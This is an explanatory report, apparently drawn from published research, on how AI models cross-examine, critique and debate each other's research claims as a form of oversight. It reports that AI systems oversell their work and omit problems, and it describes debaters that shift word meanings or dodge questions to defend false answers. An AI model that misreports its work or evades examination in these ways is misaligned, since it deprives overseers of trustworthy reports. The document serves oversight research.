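# Cross-examination between AI models as a check on research claims

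## What does it mean for one AI model to cross-examine another's research claim?

In cross-examination between AI models, one model makes a claim and a second model checks it by asking the first questions about it. If the first model's answers contradict the claim or each other, that counts against the claim. The name comes from the courtroom, where a lawyer questions the other side's witness. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) applied the courtroom procedure to language models and used it to look for errors in short factual statements.

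Research claims are harder to cross-examine. "AI scientist" systems now choose a problem, write and run the code, analyse the output and draft the paper. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey these systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and argue that the open question is no longer only whether the systems can finish a research task, but also whether anyone can verify the claims they produce.

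A research claim is a statement that its maker presents as a finding, together with the data, code or argument behind it. The generator is the model that makes the claim and answers questions about it (Cohen and colleagues call it the examinee). The examiner is the model that questions the generator to find errors. The judge, a person or a model, then decides whether to accept the claim. One model can fill several roles. In *LM vs LM*, the examiner also gives the verdict, and the same model can be both examiner and generator, with different instructions for each role.

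Suppose a generator writes a paper claiming that a training method cuts a chatbot's deceptive answers from 12% to 3%. The generator put 1,000 test questions to the chatbot before and after the training, and counted 120 deceptive answers the first time and 30 the second. It saved its code, its test questions and the chatbot's raw answers, which the examiner may or may not get to see.

### Four procedures

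A second model can scrutinise this claim under several different sets of rules, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

| Procedure | Who speaks | Who may ask questions | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-way critique | The generator once, then a critic once | Nobody | The judge |
| Cross-examination | The examiner and the generator, in turn | The examiner | The examiner itself or a separate judge |
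| Consultancy | One model that argues for one answer | Usually the judge | The judge |
| Debate | Two models that argue for opposing answers | The judge in some versions, nobody in others | The judge |

In a one-way critique, a critic model reads the paper on deceptive answers and writes down what looks wrong. The generator does not reply and the critic does not follow up. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, call this form "answer, critique, judge". It takes little compute, but the judge must decide alone whether the objection is valid, and critics sometimes report problems that do not exist.

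Cross-examination differs in that later questions depend on earlier answers. The examiner might ask how many of the 1,000 questions the chatbot refused to answer after training. If the generator answers 400, the examiner might then ask whether the total included those refusals. Suppose the generator says that it left them out. The rate is then 30 deceptive answers out of 600, or 5%, which contradicts the 3% in the claim. The contradiction shows that the statements cannot all be true, but it does not show which is false or that the generator lied.

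Consultancy also puts a single model under questioning, but here the judge asks the questions and the model tries to persuade the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced it as a baseline for measuring debate. They gave the consultant one of two answers to defend, with a 50% chance that it was the wrong one. They did this to create a deliberately bad case of a problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. In this method, people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly, so if the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound right.

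Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop, whereas Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) uses a separate name, "Propaganda", when one model makes a single speech and the judge rules without asking anything.

In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, consider this closer to how people would train a model to seek the truth. It is also closer to the situation of a generator defending a paper, since nobody told the generator to report a fall from 12% to 3%. Elasky and colleagues use the same name for a version in which the judge asks no questions, so a result about "open consultancy" may not involve questioning.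 Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that people run something like a consultancy whenever they quiz a chatbot about its own answer.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, which adds a second advocate. One debater argues that the method cut deceptive answers from 12% to 3%, and the other argues that it did not. In the version that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge first writes down how likely each answer seems, and both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and the debaters then take turns, which the judge can use to ask questions, until the judge ends the session. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the judge only reads the transcript, by default after three rounds. Khan and colleagues use the name "interactive debate" for the form in which the judge asks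 questions.

Elasky and colleagues loosen the rules differently. Their critic reads the generator's answer and may agree with it, so neither side has to defend a position it would reject. In all these versions, the opposing debater finds errors as an examiner would, but it does so by rebuttal, and the rules don't require the other side to answer its questions.

### What could be wrong with the claim

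The 3% figure could come from a miscount. The scoring script might skip answers it cannot read, or count some twice. Questions expose this when the generator's numbers don't add up, as with the 400 refusals. But if the script itself is at fault, the generator may give the same wrong total every time, and someone has to rerun the count on the raw answers.

The test questions, or close copies of them, could also appear in the training data, a problem called data leakage. The chatbot may then have memorised safe replies to those questions. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) lists data leakage among four pitfalls of AI scientist systems, alongside a poor choice of benchmark, misuse of metrics and selective reporting. An examiner can ask where the training examples came from and when the generator set the test questions aside. If the generator says it wrote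 both from the same templates, that would be a strong hint of leakage. Someone would still have to compare the two files to establish the overlap, and test the chatbot on new questions to find out how much of the fall is real.

Selective reporting is harder to detect by asking questions. If the generator trained twenty versions of the chatbot and reported the one with the lowest rate, part of the drop may be luck. An examiner can ask how many versions there were, but if the generator falsely answers "just one", the examiner has nothing to check that answer against unless it can also read the logs.

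Papers also differ on what counts as "deceptive". Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define "strategic deception" as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve something, which separates it from honest error and from saying false things without such an aim. They leave open whether a model that plays a deceptive character on request is deceiving anyone. The labelling rule in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) excludes ordinary mistakes, refusals and open disagreement. *ASSERT* (2026) rejects a definition based on intent, because nobody can identify intent from a transcript, and counts material misrepresentation instead.

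These choices can greatly change the reported deception rate. Suppose that after training, the chatbot refuses 90 of the 120 questions on which it used to deceive. Refusals are not deceptive under the *Confidently Deceptive* rule, so if they stay in the total, the rate falls from 12% to 3% even though the chatbot gives no additional honest answers. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) makes the same kind of claim, that a training method reduces deception, and compares several metrics for deception.

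Questions are probably most useful here. The examiner can describe borderline answers one at a time, ask whether each would count, and see whether the generator applies the same rule throughout. Finding out whether the original labels followed that rule requires checking the data.

Finally, the conclusion could be broader than the data. The claim "This training method cuts deceptive answers" is unqualified, but the experiment covered only one chatbot and 1,000 questions. An examiner can point out this gap using only the claim and an accurate description of the experiment. Only a new experiment can show whether the method works on other chatbots.

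A good question often identifies a check that somebody then has to carry out. Zhang and colleagues formally distinguish clarifying questions from checks. A clarifying question can guide later checks but is not itself evidence, and a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim however the model answers. For example, asking a model how it labelled the answers is a clarifying question, while drawing 20 of the labelled answers at random and reading them against the stated rule is a check. If one label in ten is wrong, a sample of 20 will include at least one wrong label about 88% of the time.

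The material for such checks is often missing. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (the starting values that make a run repeatable) or the execution traces that a reviewer would need to reproduce a result. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

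### Why there is usually no answer key

Unlike a teacher marking an arithmetic test, a reviewer of new research has no answer key. How much this hinders the review depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as writing a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a paper's results imply, have no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

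In the example, recounting the deceptive answers is a crisp task, while the fuzzy ones are deciding whether the counted behaviour should be called "deception" and how far to generalise the result to other chatbots.

People can tell whether a photograph shows a bus without being able to write down the criteria, so fuzziness alone need not be a problem. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists thought light waves travelled through. Physicists widely accepted the aether without supporting evidence. They had time to correct the mistake, but did so only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

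Bowkis and colleagues doubt that research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, has the same advantage. Nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers therefore use substitutes such as honesty tests, and must judge how well the results reflect the way a model would behave once released. If similar models write many of the papers, they may also repeat the same errors.

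A model's own account of its work is a poor substitute for an answer key. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes AI systems that oversell their work and leave out problems, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult, or not easily checked by a program. A second opinion would be most useful on those tasks.

### Measures of success

Experimenters can score a checking procedure only on claims they already know to be true or false, so most use questions with recorded answers instead of open research questions. Suppose a judge rules on 1,000 claims, 200 of which are false. It correctly rejects 120 of the false claims and wrongly rejects 30 true ones.

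| Measure | Definition | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge accuracy | Correct verdicts as a share of all verdicts | 890 of 1,000, or 89% |
| Precision | False claims as a share of the claims that the judge rejects | 120 of 150, or 80% |
| Recall | Rejected false claims as a share of all false claims | 120 of 200, or 60% |
| Share of accepted claims that are false | False claims as a share of the claims that the judge accepts | 80 of 850, or 9.4% |

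This report uses precision and recall as Cohen and colleagues do, with incorrect claims as the thing to detect. When a judge endorses a wrong answer, that counts as a missed detection and lowers recall. Elasky and colleagues call the same event a false positive.

Accuracy is the most common of these measures and the easiest to misread. A judge who accepted all 1,000 claims without looking would be right 80% of the time but would catch none of the false ones. Elasky and colleagues therefore compare procedures using the average of two F1 scores instead of accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and they compute it once for correct answers and once for incorrect ones.

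For someone who wants to rely on a claim that has passed, the last row of the table matters most, and it depends on more than the judge. Let *b* be the share of submitted claims that are false, *r* the recall, and *w* the share of true claims that the judge wrongly rejects. Then

share of accepted claims that are false = *b*(1 − *r*) / [*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *w*)].

In the example, *b* is 0.2, *r* is 0.6 and *w* is 30 out of 800, or 0.0375. If half the submitted claims were false and *r* and *w* stayed the same, the share of accepted claims that are false would rise from 9.4% to about 29%. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this error rate from the chance of accepting any given false claim, and they put a limit on the second. Experimenters who assign wrong answers half the time set *b* at 0.5, but for a stream of AI-written papers, someone would have to estimate it.

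## How can questions alone expose a false claim?

Cohen and colleagues built *LM vs LM* on the premise that a false claim tends to conflict with the same model's other answers. In their opening example, a model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, and which other gods are associated with marriage. The model now answers that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, and that Hera is Zeus's wife and the goddess of marriage. After one more question, about Hymenaeus, the examiner rejects the claim without looking anything up.

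Contradictory answers show that at least one of them is wrong, but consistent answers can all be wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) defines a consistency check as a relation that any correct set of answers must satisfy. For example, a forecaster who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% must put the chance of no rain at 40%. Answering 50% instead would show that at least one figure is wrong, but even 60% and 40% may both be badly wrong. Consistent answers therefore support a claim only to the extent that false claims lead to contradictions more often than true ones do.

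### The procedure

The examination in *LM vs LM* has three stages:

1. Setup. The examiner receives the claim and writes questions about it. The instructions asked ChatGPT to verify the claim and asked GPT-3 to prove it wrong. The generator then answers the questions one at a time.
2. Follow-up. The examiner reads the answers and states whether it has more questions. If it does, it writes them and the generator answers. This repeats until the examiner has nothing more to ask, or for at most five turns.
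3. Verdict. The examiner replies "correct" or "incorrect". Cohen and colleagues count any other reply as a rejection, and between 9% and 15% of examinations ended that way.

An examination took six or seven questions on average, with one or two rounds of follow-up. In a stronger version, the examiner runs the procedure three times, with some randomness in the follow-up questions, and rejects the claim if at least two runs end in rejection.

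The generator can stay consistent more easily because it sees its claim and its earlier answers throughout. Questioning separate copies of the generator avoids this problem. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad and Rohban, 2026) uses contradictions between parallel branches of one conversation to identify deception.

### What the 2023 experiment found

Cohen and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each of four datasets of factual questions: LAMA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. The generator answered from memory and phrased its answer as a claim. The researchers compared each claim with the dataset's answer and reviewed the apparent errors by hand. ChatGPT and GPT-3 each examined their own claims, and ChatGPT also examined those of LLaMA-7B, a smaller model, so the examiner was never weaker than the generator. All three models are now several generations old, so the scores are a historical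 baseline.

The researchers compared the procedure with simpler ways to tell whether a model is unsure. They asked the model "Are you sure?", told it to answer "I don't know" when in doubt, showed it examples of questions to decline, or used the probability it assigned to its answer. With ChatGPT in both roles on PopQA, cross-examination with the three-run vote reached an F1 of 85.4, while no baseline exceeded 65.2. Most of the gain was in recall, since the examiner caught 84% of the false claims and asking "Are you sure?" caught 36%.

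In a separate test, Cohen and colleagues asked the models for deliberately wrong answers and then examined them. With the vote, ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of these answers, depending on the dataset. This is weak evidence about a model that is trying to deceive, because nobody told the generator to keep up the falsehood under questioning.

Cohen and colleagues attribute much of the procedure's success to the follow-up questions. Without them, GPT-3's F1 fell from 78.0 to 68.3 on Natural Questions and from 77.2 to 71.1 on TriviaQA. But the higher figures come from the version with three runs and a vote. Compared with a single run, most of the loss disappears:

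| F1, GPT-3 examining GPT-3 | Three runs and a vote | One run | Without follow-up questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAMA | 79.3 | 74.1 | 73.7 |
| TriviaQA | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.1 |
| Natural Questions | 78.0 | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| PopQA | 76.4 | 72.2 | 68.3 |

The paper does not state whether the version without follow-ups also ran three times. If it ran only once, the vote explains most of the drop, and follow-ups made a clear difference only on PopQA. This matters because follow-ups distinguish cross-examination from a fixed questionnaire. The experiment shows that questioning a model about its claim works better than asking whether it is sure, but not how much it helps to base later questions on earlier answers.

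### How far to trust a verdict

On PopQA, about 18% of the claims that the examiner accepts are false, which the F1 of 85.4 does not show. Of ChatGPT's claims on that dataset, 54.4% were false, or 544 out of every 1,000. With a recall of 84%, the examiner rejects 457 of those 544 and accepts the other 87. With a precision of 87%, it also rejects about 68 of the 456 true claims, or 15%. It therefore accepts 475 claims in total, including the 87 false ones. This agrees with Cohen and colleagues' finding that about 82% of accepted claims were correct.

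Now suppose only 10% of the claims are false and the examiner makes errors at the same rates, missing 16% of false claims and rejecting 15% of true ones.

| Out of 1,000 claims | 54.4% false | 10% false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False claims rejected | 457 | 84 |
| True claims rejected | 68 | 135 |
| False claims accepted | 87 | 16 |
| True claims accepted | 388 | 765 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 87% | 38% |
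| Share of accepted claims that are false | 18% | 2% |

The same examiner now wrongly rejects more true claims than it catches false ones. With *b* for the share of claims that are false, *r* for recall and *w* for the share of true claims rejected, as before, the odds that a rejected claim is false are

*b*/(1 − *b*) × *r*/*w*.

Here *r*/*w* is 0.84/0.15, or about 5.6. A rejection therefore multiplies the odds that a claim is false by about 5.6, whatever the starting odds. If those are 1 to 9, they rise to about 5.6 to 9, so the claim is still more likely true than false.

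Discarding every rejected claim would be a mistake in that case, because the examiner's accuracy would be 85%, worse than the 90% a judge would get by accepting everything. The rejections would still help a person decide where to look, since checking only the 219 rejected claims would find 84 of the 100 errors.

The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same as false claims become rarer. They probably would not, because a better model's remaining errors may be harder to expose by questioning.

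### False answers that agree with each other

To see why examinations failed, Cohen and colleagues read 96 transcripts, half of them from examinations that reached the wrong verdict. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the generator had also answered at least one of the questions wrongly. Among false claims that the examiner caught, this happened about half the time. They explain that the model may have learned a set of false facts that fit together, so further questions only bring out more of them. The 80% comes from a small sample, since at most 48 of the transcripts were failures, and in some of those the examiner had rejected a true claim.

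One published failure has a different cause: the examiner accepted a false claim even though the answers contradicted each other. ChatGPT, which served as both generator and examiner, claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. Under questioning, the generator gave the shape eight faces, twelve edges and eight vertices, with three edges meeting at each vertex. The edge and vertex counts are consistent, since eight vertices with three edges each make 24 edge ends, or twelve edges. But in any convex solid with flat faces, the vertices minus the edges plus the faces equal two, and 8 − 12 + 8 is four. The generator had combined the faces of an octahedron with the vertices of a cube. It also said that some of the vertices lie at the centres of the faces.

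Newer models miss contradictions too. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested several models on papers about microbes and cancer, in which human readers had found 13 contradictions. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 found any of them, and they found just one. GPT-5 also found five that the human evaluator had missed, so a model and a person may catch different contradictions.

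Consistent errors are a deeper problem because they contain no contradiction to notice. Researchers have studied them mostly with methods that look for inconsistency without a dialogue. In *InterrogateLLM* (2024), the model tries several times to reconstruct the question from its own answer, and differences between the reconstructions suggest that the answer is made up. Scientific American describes a study in *Nature*, co-written by Jannik Kossen of the University of Oxford, in which a second model compares several answers from the first and looks for "inconsistent stories".

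*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested the method from the *Nature* study on errors that a model repeats. An error counted as self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 further attempts. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the method scored 0.88 on errors that varied between attempts, but 0.46 on self-consistent errors. This score is the chance that the method rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

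Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that pattern holds for newer models, a better generator will make fewer mistakes but repeat a larger share of them. An examiner has some advantage over these methods because it asks different questions instead of the same one 15 times. Even so, the assumed recall of 84% is probably too optimistic for a generator that is wrong only 10% of the time.

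The link between consistency and truth is real but weak. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and setting it tested, but none above 0.6. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model tested but had the lowest correlation, 0.20. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, after allowing for the models' scores on standard tests.

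Removing a contradiction does not necessarily bring the answers closer to the truth, either. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) point out that just adjusting a model's forecasts until they agree can make them less accurate. They used contradictions to identify which reasoning to reconsider, training a supervising model to read the reasoning behind conflicting forecasts and revise the forecasts together. This improved the accuracy score of a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 by 9.3% and reduced inconsistency by 82–90%.

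### Newer examiners

Later work has developed the questioning further, but it has mostly tested things other than whether a factual claim is true.

*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) aims to improve the questions. Its system breaks a model's explanation into short statements, turns these into yes-or-no questions and records the answer the model should give if it is consistent. Human annotators then graded the questions. In the best version, 45% received top marks, meaning that the question could reveal a contradiction and the recorded answer was right, while 30% failed outright. When the researchers simply told a language model to write the questions, 38% received top marks. These grades do not show how many false claims the system would catch.

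*PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a modern version of the 2023 procedure. GPT-5 questions chatbots that play ordinary people, for example to stand in for human survey participants. It asks 10 standard questions about age, work and family, then 40 more that build on the answers. During the interview it searches the web for the places and institutions the chatbot mentions, and at the end it repeats the first 10 questions. Another model then looks for contradictions.

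That model compares each answer with everything the chatbot said before, because some contradictions involve more than two statements. One chatbot gave its spouse's name, said that the person of that name had died in 2004, and dated the marriage to 2018. No two of these statements conflict, but all three together do. The contradiction over refusals in the chatbot paper also involves three statements: that there were 400 refusals, that they were left out, and that the rate was 30 in 1,000.

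Kim and colleagues also count evasion against the chatbot. One group of chatbots, built on a model trained to be consistent, almost never contradicted themselves but gave a real answer to only 20% of the questions. Without a penalty for evasion, a generator could pass an examination by avoiding the questions.

The study also put 63 real people through the same interview, answering about their own lives. By the evaluating model's count, they contradicted themselves in about 6% of their answers. Five of the eight groups of role-playing chatbots did so less often. The people still came first overall, because most of the chatbots dodged more questions and offered fewer checkable facts.

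The way an examiner asks questions can also lead a model to contradict a true claim. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged nine models eight times on each question they had answered correctly, with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or "Most people disagree with this." GPT-OSS-120B abandoned its correct answer at least once on 30 of 621 questions, and Claude 4.5 did so on 347 of 664. Suggesting a particular wrong answer was one of the two most effective challenges for every model. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), repeating "You are wrong" cut the accuracy of the small model GPT-4.1-nano on maths problems from 31.5% to as low as 19.1%.

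An examiner that asks "Wasn't the rate really 5%?" may get a yes from a generator that had correctly reported 3%. Asking "What was the rate?" avoids suggesting an answer.

### Questions for the chatbot paper

Cohen and colleagues sorted the questions in their transcripts into types. In about 60% of the examinations, the examiner rephrased the claim as a question, and in about half it asked a similar question in different words. For 70% of the errors that GPT-3 caught and 87.5% of those that ChatGPT caught, the examiner asked about things that must be true if the claim is true. ChatGPT broke the claim into smaller questions in about 75% of its examinations, and GPT-3 in about 10%. Both models asked for outside evidence about 30% of the time.

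All of these types apply to the paper that claims a fall in deceptive answers from 12% to 3%:

| Type of question | Example | Answer that would count against the claim | What a consistent answer leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim turned into a question | How many of the 1,000 answers after training were deceptive? | Any number other than 30 | Whether the script counted correctly |
| Same question in other words | How many answers after training were not deceptive? | Any number other than 970 | Whether the generator is only repeating its earlier figure |
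| Implication | What did the chatbot do on the questions where it stopped deceiving? | An account that covers fewer than 90 questions | Whether the new answers are honest |
| Smaller questions | How many answers were honest, deceptive, refused or unreadable? | Numbers that do not add up to 1,000 | Whether each answer is in the right group |
| Request for evidence | Which file holds the label for each answer? | No file, or one that does not exist | What the file contains |

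An examiner can also ask about something it has made up. Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, had GPT-5.1 question nine models about well-known concepts and then ask for the views of an expert who does not exist. Baxi reports that the models went along with the invention about 18% of the time. The study is small and by a single independent researcher, but the method is easy to apply to research claims. The examiner could ask the generator what changed in a second scoring script that never existed. If the generator describes the changes, its confirmation of other details is weak evidence.

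The examiner can also ask about the design of the experiment. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) instructs language models to criticise machine-learning papers by looking for comparisons in which the older method was tuned less carefully, metrics that favour the new method by construction, and test questions that overlap with the training data. In the example, the examiner could ask whether the chatbot received the same instructions before and after training. If the generator says that it added "always be honest" only for the second test, the fall may be due to that sentence instead of the training. This answer weakens the claim without contradicting anything the generator said earlier.

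A faulty scoring script is the hardest error to expose with questions. Suppose the script labels every answer it cannot parse as "not deceptive", and 50 deceptive answers after training were in a format it could not parse. The true count is 80, or 8%, but the generator reports 30 deceptive answers and 970 others, which add up to 1,000. It names the right file and explains its labelling rule. It can answer many more questions about the totals without contradicting itself, because it bases every reply on the same faulty count.

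This is also why success on trivia may not carry over to research. Cohen and colleagues treat the model itself as the source of information. A model has probably read about Hera in thousands of places, so questions from different angles can draw on different memories, and some of those may be right when the claim is wrong. But the result of a new experiment exists only in the experiment's files. If the generator took the number 30 from the script's output, it has no second memory that could conflict with that number.

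A reader with the raw answers can find the fault quickly. About 5% of the 970 answers marked "not deceptive" are mislabeled, so a reader who checks 60 of them at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one error.

The examiner could also use its questions to compare the paper with the data. *Cross-Examination Framework*, by Raha, Christophe and colleagues, does something similar for translations, summaries and clinical notes. Its system writes questions from both the original text and the new one, and uses them to check the two texts against each other. In the example, the examiner would ask how many answers after training were deceptive. The paper gives 30, but a correct count of the raw answers gives 80, which contradicts the paper.

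## What does cross-examination add to a debate between two models?

Questions alone would probably miss the faulty scoring script. A debate can expose it if the opposing debater has read the chatbot's raw answers and can show one of them to the judge. But a debater can also avoid losing by changing what its words mean during the argument. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues proposed a remedy called cross-examination, which lets a debater question earlier copies of its opponent that don't know what was said later.

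### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In the game Irving and colleagues designed, both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each benefits from exposing the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say this claim has to be tested separately for each setting.

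"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates debate with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind, so neither has to list every advantage of both places.

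A dispute over a total can narrow in the same way. In the chatbot paper, the faulty script counted 30 deceptive answers among the 1,000 instead of 80. When the opposing debater disputes the 30, the generator has to say how many fall in each half of the list. Suppose it gives 16 and 14, while the true counts are 42 and 38. If a total is wrong, the count for at least one of its halves must be wrong too, however the generator divides it. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the generator splits that half again, and so on. At each split, the judge only checks that the generator's numbers add up. After at most ten splits, one answer is left, which the script labelled "not deceptive" and the opponent considers deceptive, and the judge reads it.

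The opponent must be able to identify which half contains an error, and the judge must be able to see the real answer at the end. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin.

### Why a weak judge can settle hard problems

Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers as their example of splitting a total. About 10³⁰ numbers have up to 100 binary digits, far too many to check one by one. But a debate about how many of them are prime needs only about 100 splits before the judge tests a single number.

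They generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a procedure *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. *H* reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements, and returns true or false. The more turns the debaters take, the harder the problems that *H* can settle:

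| Who speaks before the judge decides | What perfect play determines | Class of problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Whether *H*(*q*) is true | P |
| One model, once | Whether some statement *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true | NP |
| Two models, once each | Whether some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) true for every reply *y* | Σ₂P |
| Two models, for a number of turns that grows polynomially with the question | The same, with many alternating turns | PSPACE |

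When two models each speak once, the generator wins only if its statement holds up against every possible reply. The judge hears just one reply, but a perfect opponent would choose the most damaging one, so the judge doesn't need to hear the others.

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting the primes belongs there because a computer could test the numbers one at a time and store only a running total. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

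They call this an analogy, since they don't expect trained models to play perfectly or to solve everything in PSPACE. They also meant debate mainly as a way to train models. A model that had learned to win debates honestly could later answer without one. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes added that a single transcript is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser raised the objections that mattered. Someone who uses one debate to check one paper therefore depends heavily on the opposing debater's skill.

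### Debates between people

Barnes and colleagues ran debates at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people in place of models. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. Debaters who understood the physics argued before judges who did not. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a wrong one by any means.

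Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Their early debates, in which both sides wrote freely, did not work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

Debaters sometimes evaded questions. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than others. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a question of their own. The judge soon lost track of which objections each side had answered. Often the debaters repeated their most persuasive points in slightly different words.

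Dishonest debaters also took control of the framing. They divided the problem in a misleading way, then made individually true claims that led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate attacking this framing than when they presented their own case.

Barnes and colleagues therefore introduced stricter rules. Both sides write at the same time. Each supports its position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and objects to the other's argument. A debater can accept an objection or challenge it, and a challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The judge's ruling on the last round decides the whole debate.

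Someone also has to choose which objection to pursue. The 2020 rules left this to the dishonest debater to make the test harder. Barnes described a different rule to Filan, in which either debater may choose but takes a small penalty each time. An honest debater makes up for the penalties by reaching a real flaw and winning, while a dishonest one keeps taking them without finding a flaw.

The stricter rules made ambiguity a bigger problem. Debaters could rarely define a term precisely in 250 characters, and the judge focused on one small part of the argument at a time.

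### How "between 5 and 10" changes meaning

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the problem with a debate about prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Part of the argument is that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. To defend that count, the debater claims that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10.

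If the opponent attacks the first count, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent attacks the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Either defence sounds fine alone, but together they count 5 twice. No single meaning of "between" rescues the argument:

| Meaning of "between" | Three primes between 0 and 5? | Two primes between 5 and 10? | Do the two counts add up to the total up to 10? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
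| Includes both ends | True: 2, 3, 5 | True: 5, 7 | No, 5 counts twice |
| Includes only the upper end | True: 2, 3, 5 | False: only 7 | Yes |
| Includes only the lower end | False: only 2, 3 | True: 5, 7 | Yes |
| Includes neither end | False: only 2, 3 | False: only 7 | No, 5 is missing |

In such a simple case, the honest debater could point out that 5 appears twice. This was harder in the physics debates. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a bubble in an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. Displacement increases if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but not if it means the ice and the air together. The debater used whichever meaning helped defend the point under attack.

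Explaining this to a judge who doesn't know the subject can take more space than is available. The judge can't simply rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters also have to use short, imprecise phrases.

A research paper can also shift between two definitions of a word. Suppose the chatbot now refuses the questions it used to answer deceptively, and the generator argues that deception fell and that the chatbot therefore became more honest. Deception fell only if "deceptive" excludes refusals, but this shows greater honesty only if "deceptive" covers every failure to answer honestly, including refusals. The generator can defend each step by using the definition that supports it.

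### Questioning an earlier copy

Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, a debater can cross-examine its opponent instead of making an argument:

1. The debater picks something that the opponent wrote earlier and asks a question about it in at most 200 characters.
2. A copy of the opponent, as it was just after writing that text, answers in at most 200 characters. The copy knows nothing about the rest of the debate.
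3. The debater can put the question to several such copies, perhaps ten, and show the judge whichever answer it likes.

A language model can easily be returned to an earlier point in the debate by deleting the later messages from its input. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answer that the debater chooses to show.

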